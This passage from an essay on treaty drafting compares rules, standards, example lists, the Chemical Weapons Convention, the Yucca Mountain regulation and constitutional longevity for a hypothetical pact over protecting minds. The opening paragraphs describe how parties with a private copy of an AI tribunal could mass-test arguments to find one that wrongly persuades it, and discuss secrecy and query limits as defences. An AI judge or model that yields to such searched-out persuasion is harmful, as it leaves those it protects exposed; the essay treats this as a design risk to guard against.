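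Suppose one in a million of the arguments the Builders could make would wrongly persuade the tribunal to allow a suffering mind. If they have a private copy of the tribunal and can test 1,000 arguments a second, they can try a million in about 17 minutes, with a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. If they have no copy and can bring only one case a year, a million attempts take a million years, but the chance of success is still 63 percent. Even a well-guarded tribunal therefore needs a way to reverse its mistakes.

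A copy of the tribunal's mind would let honest Builders predict every ruling, but dishonest Builders could use it to practice getting past the judge. The Stewards therefore have good reason to keep that mind secret and limit how often anyone may question it, though honest Builders would then plan with less certainty. The allotment clause hardly has this problem, because both parties can read the catalogue as often as they like without changing who owns a star.

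## Terms that combine fixed definitions with stated purposes

Few treaties, statutes or contracts consist only of rules or only of standards. Drafters often want people to be able to look up most answers without letting them escape through the gaps, so they combine both in one term. Lawyers have long experience with four ways of doing this:

| Form | Settled *ex ante* | Settled *ex post* |
|---|---|---|
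| Presumptive rule | A result for every case the rule covers | Whether a particular case gives enough reason to depart from that result |
| List of examples with a general closing phrase | The items on the list | Which other items are of the same kind |
| Broad prohibition with fixed lists for inspection | The purpose of the ban, and what inspectors routinely check | Whether conduct outside the lists breaches the ban |
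| Detailed text with an amendment procedure | The whole current text, and the way to change it | Later parties' replacements for parts of the text, which normally govern only later conduct |

### Rules that usually apply

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as an entrenched generalization. Lawmakers who want only responsible people to drive might set a minimum age of sixteen, knowing that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. An official who treats the age limit as a rule of thumb will let a careful fifteen-year-old drive, but one who treats it as entrenched will refuse, because the rule is itself a reason to refuse even when refusing doesn't serve its purpose. A third official might decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule among those merits. Schauer regards these as points on a continuum. He thinks that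 in the legal systems he knows best, rules have presumptive force, so judges follow them unless they have a strong reason not to.

In Kaplow's terms, a presumptive rule saves people most of what an ordinary rule would save them on advice, because they can usually rely on the stated result, and it requires a full inquiry only in unusual cases. A presumptive protection clause would forbid any mind with the activity pattern in the annex unless the Builders showed that that particular mind did not suffer. It would allow any other mind unless the Stewards showed that it suffered.

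One of these two departures from the annex is harder to accept than the other. Schauer compares a restaurant that admits a guide dog despite a sign reading "No dogs allowed" with one that uses the same sign to keep out bears and pigs. Extending a rule seems a bolder use of authority than making an exception to it, though he warns that this depends on which mistakes one fears more. The Stewards would worry much more about failing to extend the rule to a case like the bear, since they want the clause to cover any suffering mind that nobody had listed.

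The treaty should also limit the reasons a tribunal may use to depart from the annex. Schauer distinguishes considering the purpose behind one rule from considering everything that might matter. If the tribunal could consider only the rule's purpose, it could depart from the annex only because a mind did or did not suffer. If it could consider everything, it could also excuse a suffering mind because that mind was doing valuable research.

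Presumptive rules fail when too many people ask for exceptions. Suppose that a dispute costs 10 more to decide under a standard than under the annex, that the annex gives the wrong answer in 5 percent of disputes, and that each wrong answer costs 100. Applying the annex strictly then costs an average of 5 per dispute in mistakes, while a standard costs 10 in extra work. If arguing for an exception costs 15, and the tribunal always decides correctly, a presumptive rule has these costs:

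| Share of disputes in which someone asks for an exception | Average cost per dispute |
|---|---|
| 5 percent, all of them deserving | 0.75 |
| One-third | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 10 |
| All | 15 |

The presumptive rule is by far the cheapest of the three if parties make requests only when they should, but the most expensive if every party that loses under it makes one. The treaty could discourage weak requests by making a party whose request fails pay the other's costs, or by requiring clear and convincing evidence.

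A deeper objection is that a tribunal can't tell whether a reason is strong enough without examining it. Schauer's account seems to require judges to glance at considerations outside a rule and then, usually, apply the rule anyway. *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases* (1991), a reply in the same journal, questions whether judges can "peek" in this way without fully engaging with what they see. The objection is hard to answer for the slow mind, because the tribunal would have to study the mind closely just to decide whether to reopen the question. It matters less for a familiar design, where an earlier ruling has dealt with the obvious arguments.

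If the tribunal grants exceptions in 5 percent of disputes for ten thousand years and then in 40 percent, the parties have good evidence that the annex has gone out of date, though the exception rate reflects only mistakes that someone reports.

### Lists that end in "and the like"

Drafters can also cover unforeseen cases by giving examples and telling the tribunal to treat similar things the same way. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, argue that scholars of rules and standards have overlooked this form. They define a catalog as a list of two or more items that have something in common, followed by a general phrase such as "and the like". The named items work as rules. For anything else, a court has to identify what the named items have in common and decide whether the new item shares it.

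Parchomovsky and Stein give the example of a law against leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked car. The law is not a standard, because a court can't excuse someone who left a dog there, however good the reason. It is not quite a rule either, because the court has to decide whether it covers rabbits and hamsters. They think an alligator falls outside the law even if its owner adopted it, because people don't ordinarily keep alligators at home for company. In their view, the court may only ask whether alligators resemble the animals on the list, not whether protecting them would reduce cruelty.

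This restriction makes catalogs more predictable than standards, but it can defeat the law's purpose. In a 1990 case from the District of Columbia, a man slammed his wife's head against a toilet bowl, and prosecutors charged him with assault using a dangerous weapon. The statute covered pistols, other firearms and any "other dangerous or deadly weapon", and gave examples that included shotguns, knives and razors. The court held that a toilet bowl was not a dangerous weapon because nothing on the list was stationary, though it accepted that a fixed bowl could injure her as badly as a detached one. Parchomovsky and Stein present the decision as a model of how to read a catalog, and note that a court applying a standard would have reached the opposite result.

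A protection clause that forbade "burning pain, terror, despair and the like" could likewise fail to cover the slow mind if its examples all happened to be fast.

Judges may also disagree about what the items in a list have in common. Scribes (2022), a society of legal writers, recounts how an officer inspecting a fishing vessel found fish smaller than federal law allowed and set them aside. The crew later threw them overboard, and prosecutors charged the captain, John Yates, under a statute against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". In 2015 the Supreme Court narrowly ruled for Yates. IPWatchdog's *Sounds Fishy* (2019) explains that a fish was not a "tangible object" in this statute, although it is one in ordinary English. The teaching note to H2O's *Yates v. United States* notes that the main opinion and the dissent applied the same principle about lists differently.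 *The Association Game* (Ziemnick, 2025) reports that interpreters struggle to find a common theme in such lists, and that some scholars think judges use the search to bring in their own policy views.

Parchomovsky and Stein consider it a strength that courts add to catalogs, because each addition makes the common feature easier to see. Over a very long period, though, the additions could move the catalog away from its original examples. If each new item shares 90 percent of the relevant features of the one before, and the losses are independent, the tenth addition will share only about 35 percent of the original item's features.

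Drafters can prevent much of this by stating what the examples have in common. The result is an intent-based clause with illustrations, which Thomas's *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (2023) recommends in some cases. Thomas's third question is whether a precise term would contain serious omissions or let the other side evade it. If so, he advises a vague term, with precise illustrations added if his later questions point to precision. The annex has both faults, so the Stewards would answer yes. In one of the later questions, Thomas favors precision when the term is central to the deal, as the protection clause certainly is, so the Stewards should ask for a stated purpose with worked examples.

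### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, separates what it forbids from what its inspectors routinely check. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical, or an ingredient for making it, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't rely on toxicity, and law enforcement.

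Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers chemicals that nobody had invented in 1997, and it lets a waterworks keep chlorine while forbidding an army to put it in a bomb. A list of banned chemicals could not allow one use and forbid the other, because it would have to either include chlorine or leave it out.

But inspectors can't examine the purpose of every chemical in every factory, so an annex to the convention lists specific chemicals and chemical families in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for a few permitted purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene. Factories that handle these chemicals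 above set quantities must declare them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the convention, the schedules identify chemicals for verification, so a chemical's absence from them doesn't make it lawful as a weapon.

The Novichok nerve agents tested this design. Soviet chemists had secretly developed them from the 1970s, and the agents' structures fell outside every family in the schedules. In March 2018, attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

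The attack violated the convention as written, because the convention bans using any toxic chemical to poison people. In November 2019, the member states agreed to change the schedules for the first time, adopting one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The changes took effect on June 7, 2020, and expanded Schedule 1 to include two families of Novichok agents, one further Novichok compound, and a separate class of nerve agents called carbamates.

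| | Under the ban | Under the schedules |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 to June 2020 | Forbidden as weapons | On no schedule, so outside the one-tonne limit and the routine inspections for Schedule 1 chemicals |
| Since June 7, 2020 | Forbidden as weapons | The named compound and the members of the two families are on Schedule 1, but related agents outside them are not |

In August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the changes to the list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled chemicals in two of the new entries. The agent was not on any schedule, but the ban covered it too.

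The convention also makes its lists easier to change than its purpose. A change to the schedules takes effect if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, all the members can decide together. An amendment to the ban fails if a single state votes against it at the amending conference.

This form of drafting has two weak points. One is that enforcing a ban on purposes depends on evidence of purpose. The OPCW could confirm which chemical the Salisbury attackers had used, but that didn't establish who had sent them. Member states can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. States that illegally make unlisted agents in secret can therefore avoid routine scrutiny. The Builders would have the same reason to design minds that inspectors were not looking for.

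Permitted purposes can also be vague. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an opioid aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The drafters had left open whether "law enforcement" covered such chemicals, and governments disagreed about it for years. In December 2021, nineteen years after the siege, the member states decided, by 85 votes to 10 with many abstentions, that using aerosols of this type was inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

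### A regulation for a million years

Drafters can also write everything in detail and provide a way to change it. Such a text is a set of rules at any moment, and later choices fall to the parties or an agency more than to a tribunal. This approach fails if one side can block necessary changes, if nobody notices that the text needs changing, or if amendment is so easy that the stronger side can rewrite the bargain. By the earlier calculation of review costs, regular revision is worthwhile only for terms that people use often.

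The United States has a detailed regulation of this kind with a million-year horizon. It applies to a proposed underground store for spent nuclear fuel at Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), part of an unofficial but continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, was still in force in July 2026. It sets these limits for the person most exposed to leaks from an undisturbed store:

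| Time after closure | Highest permitted dose a year | Separate limits for groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 15 millirems (150 microsieverts) | Yes |
| From 10,000 to 1 million years | 100 millirems (1 millisievert) | No |

For comparison, an average American receives roughly 300 millirems a year from natural sources. To get a licence, the Department of Energy, which would build the store, must show a "reasonable expectation" of staying within the limits. Under the regulation, this requires less than absolute proof, so the rules include a standard.

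The first version, issued in 2001, stopped at 10,000 years. But a 1992 statute had required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits on advice from the National Academy of Sciences, and according to the EPA's website, the academy had recommended protecting people at the time of peak risk. In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year period because it was not "based upon and consistent with" that advice. The court didn't find the limits too weak or choose a new period. Resilience's *Court Deals Blow to Effort to Bury Nuclear Waste in Nevada* (2004) reported that the judges quoted the academy's view that a million years was possible. The EPA's revision of the standards (2008) added the second period and defined a million years as the end of the time for which geologists can project the site's behavior within reasonable bounds.

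Projecting a dose that far ahead requires assumptions about who will live there. Under the regulation, the department must assume that society, the living environment, human biology, knowledge and technology will stay as they are when it applies for a licence, but it must allow for changes in climate, geology and groundwater using "cautious, but reasonable assumptions". The exposed person is an imaginary resident who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, drinks two litres of it a day, and otherwise eats and lives like the average person in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley today. The department must also assume that someone will drill for water straight through a decayed waste container, using today's drilling methods.

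Freezing these facts makes the limits verifiable, because engineers can calculate the dose and the regulator can check their work. Without the freeze, the department could argue that people will have cured cancer by the year 50,000, the state of Nevada could argue that they will live underground beside the waste, and neither could prove the other wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* notes that the academy found no scientific basis for predicting human behavior thousands of years ahead.

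The calculation also leaves out much that could decide whether anyone gets hurt. People might become more or less sensitive to radiation, build a city on the site, or dig up the fuel on purpose. The department has to show only that the store would be safe for people like today's Nevadans if they lived there for a million years. That is a reasonable basis for deciding one licence now, because the government can't wait to see who will live there. But it would be a poor model for the protection clause, because assuming that minds stay as they are today would exclude the ones the parties find hardest to judge. The parties don't have to judge those minds now, since a tribunal will exist in the year 400,000 that can examine them then.

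Even in the physical part of the analysis, the department may ignore any event with less than one chance in 100 million of happening in a given year. Over a million years, an event at that threshold has about a 1 percent chance of happening.

The drafters expected some of their numbers to go out of date. To calculate a dose, the department multiplies the radiation reaching each organ by a weight for that organ's sensitivity. The EPA printed the weights in an appendix but allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides on the licence, to accept newer ones. The Commission may do so only if scientific bodies have agreed on the new weights, the EPA has adopted them in its general guidance, and they fit the existing method of calculation. Allowing for changes was prudent, because the international radiation commission had already revised its weights in 2007. It cut the weight for the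 reproductive organs from 0.20, the value in the EPA's appendix, to 0.08, and raised the weight for the breast from 0.05 to 0.12.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the longer period in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009). Congress later stopped funding the project, and nobody has built the repository. Rules meant to cover long periods can themselves be short-lived. The regulation's original 10,000-year limit lasted about three years before the court struck it down.

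### Whether detail shortens a text's life

National constitutions offer more evidence about amendable texts, because there have been hundreds of them and historians know when most began and ended. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, uses a dataset of more than 900 constitutions written since 1789 and estimates that half of all constitutions end within 19 years. More detailed constitutions tended to last longer, although many American lawyers have assumed that a constitution should be short and general if it is to last. Constitutions also tended to last longer if they were easier to amend or if more groups had helped to make them.

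In *Was James Madison Wrong?* (1999), Christopher Hammons similarly found that longer American state constitutions with more policy detail had lasted longer than short ones confined to a framework of government. He studied the roughly 145 constitutions that the states had adopted and separated provisions that set up this framework from provisions about particular policies.

Elkins and his colleagues suggest that detail helps because it forces drafters to share information and settle their differences early, and because groups that win specific provisions have a reason to defend the whole text. Both explanations are plausible for a treaty. But nobody assigned constitutions to countries at random, and other explanations are possible:

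- Drafters in a stable country may have more time to write a long text, and the stability may be what preserves it.
- Amendments add length, so a constitution may be long because it is old. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring texts at adoption.
- The early American state constitutions were mostly short, and several Southern states replaced theirs repeatedly during secession and Reconstruction. The Civil War killed those texts, whatever their length.

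A constitution can also last in name while its content changes. Voters amended Alabama's highly detailed 1901 constitution more than 900 times before ratifying a reorganized version in 2022, while the US Constitution has 27 amendments. If Alabama's text lasted because people kept rewriting it, the Stewards can learn little from its long life about whether a definition that neither side can change will keep serving its purpose.

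Detail would need to have an enormous effect on survival to matter over a million years. A median life of 19 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 3.6 percent a year. If greater detail halved that risk, the median would rise to 38 years, but the chance of surviving a thousand years would still be only about one in 80 million. The studies are therefore evidence against the belief that detailed texts must be short-lived, but they do not support the idea that detail alone could preserve a treaty over geological time. A treaty with an AI enforcer would also face different dangers from those that end constitutions.

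### The running agreement in mixed form

The Stewards and the Builders can now combine these methods. For the allotment clause, a named list should do nearly all the work, with a narrow purpose for cases where the list gives no usable answer:

> 1. Each star in the annexed catalogue belongs to the party named beside its entry, wherever the star later drifts.
> 2. Each body orbiting a listed star at signing belongs to that star's owner, and remains that owner's property if it leaves the orbit for any reason.
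> 3. If the entries conflict over an object, the tribunal divides it so that each party keeps, as nearly as possible, the matter that the entries gave it.
> 4. Objects that the entries don't cover go to the parties in turn, in the order the tribunal records them.
> 5. The tribunal may not reassign a star for any purpose, including fairness, if the entries on it are clear.

Paragraph 2 covers the planet that drifts away and the scheme of towing planets to another star. A harder case is a close pair of stars with different owners that spiral together and merge, as astronomers believe two stars did in the 2008 outburst of V1309 Scorpii. After the merger, the entries give the same object to both parties. If the Stewards' star had the mass of the Sun and the Builders' star had half that, paragraph 3 would give the Stewards two-thirds of the merged star and the Builders one-third.

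That answer is clear, but it favors the Builders. A star's light rises roughly as the 3.5th power of its mass, so the merged star would shine about four times as brightly as the Sun. The Stewards' share would give them nearly three times the light they had before, and the Builders' share nearly sixteen times. Nobody loses light, so the clause still works after an accidental merger. But the Builders would have a strong reason to cause such mergers, and the draft doesn't stop them. The parties need to add that whoever causes a conflict between entries gains nothing from it. They could also give both stars of every close pair to the same owner before they sign, so that the tribunal would only have to decide on pairs that form later.

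For the protection clause, the stated purpose comes first, and the lists serve it:

> 1. Neither party may create or run a mind in a state that is bad for that mind, whatever the mind is made of and however fast it runs.
> 2. This aim does not change. The tribunal applies it using the best evidence available when it rules, even if the signatories believed otherwise.
> 3. The following examples illustrate the aim and do not limit it:
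>    - A mind struggles to escape a burning sensation. This is forbidden because the state is bad for the mind, whether or not it screams.
>    - A machine screams and flinches, but good evidence shows that it feels nothing. This is allowed.
>    - A mind accepts pain to finish a task it has chosen, and can stop whenever it likes. This is allowed because the mind is pursuing its own ends.
> 4. Inspectors look for the activity patterns in the annex. The tribunal presumes that a mind with a listed pattern breaches this clause, unless its maker proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. The absence of a listed pattern proves nothing.
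> 5. The tribunal may add or remove patterns after hearing both parties, and neither party may veto the change.
> 6. A party must obtain the tribunal's permission before it runs a new design. If the tribunal cannot decide from the evidence and the aim, nobody may run the design until both parties agree.

This draft uses all four forms. Paragraph 1 states a broad purpose, as the chemical weapons ban does, and the annex has a limited role, like the ban's schedules. The examples work like a catalog, and the drafters have stated what they have in common. The patterns create a presumption, and paragraph 5 keeps the patterns current. The slow mind's speed no longer puts it outside the clause. Nor does a pause of a thousandth of a second, because a mind can breach the clause without showing a listed pattern.

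The third example is the most open to attack. Suppose the Builders design a mind that wants to do extremely painful work. It can stop at any moment, but they have shaped its wishes so that it never will. This case fits the example almost word for word. The Stewards would reply that the example was meant for something like a marathon runner, and that a life of continuous agony is bad for whoever lives it. The Builders would answer that a state can't be bad for a mind that knows all about it and still prefers it.

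More science might not settle this, as with the slow mind that would not give up its struggle, so paragraph 2 doesn't help. Paragraph 6 therefore decides the case, but only by default and against the Builders, who may not run the mind until the Stewards agree. If the drafters limited the example to minds whose wishes nobody had designed, the Builders would lose its protection even for a mind that enjoyed hard exercise, because they design the wishes of all their minds.
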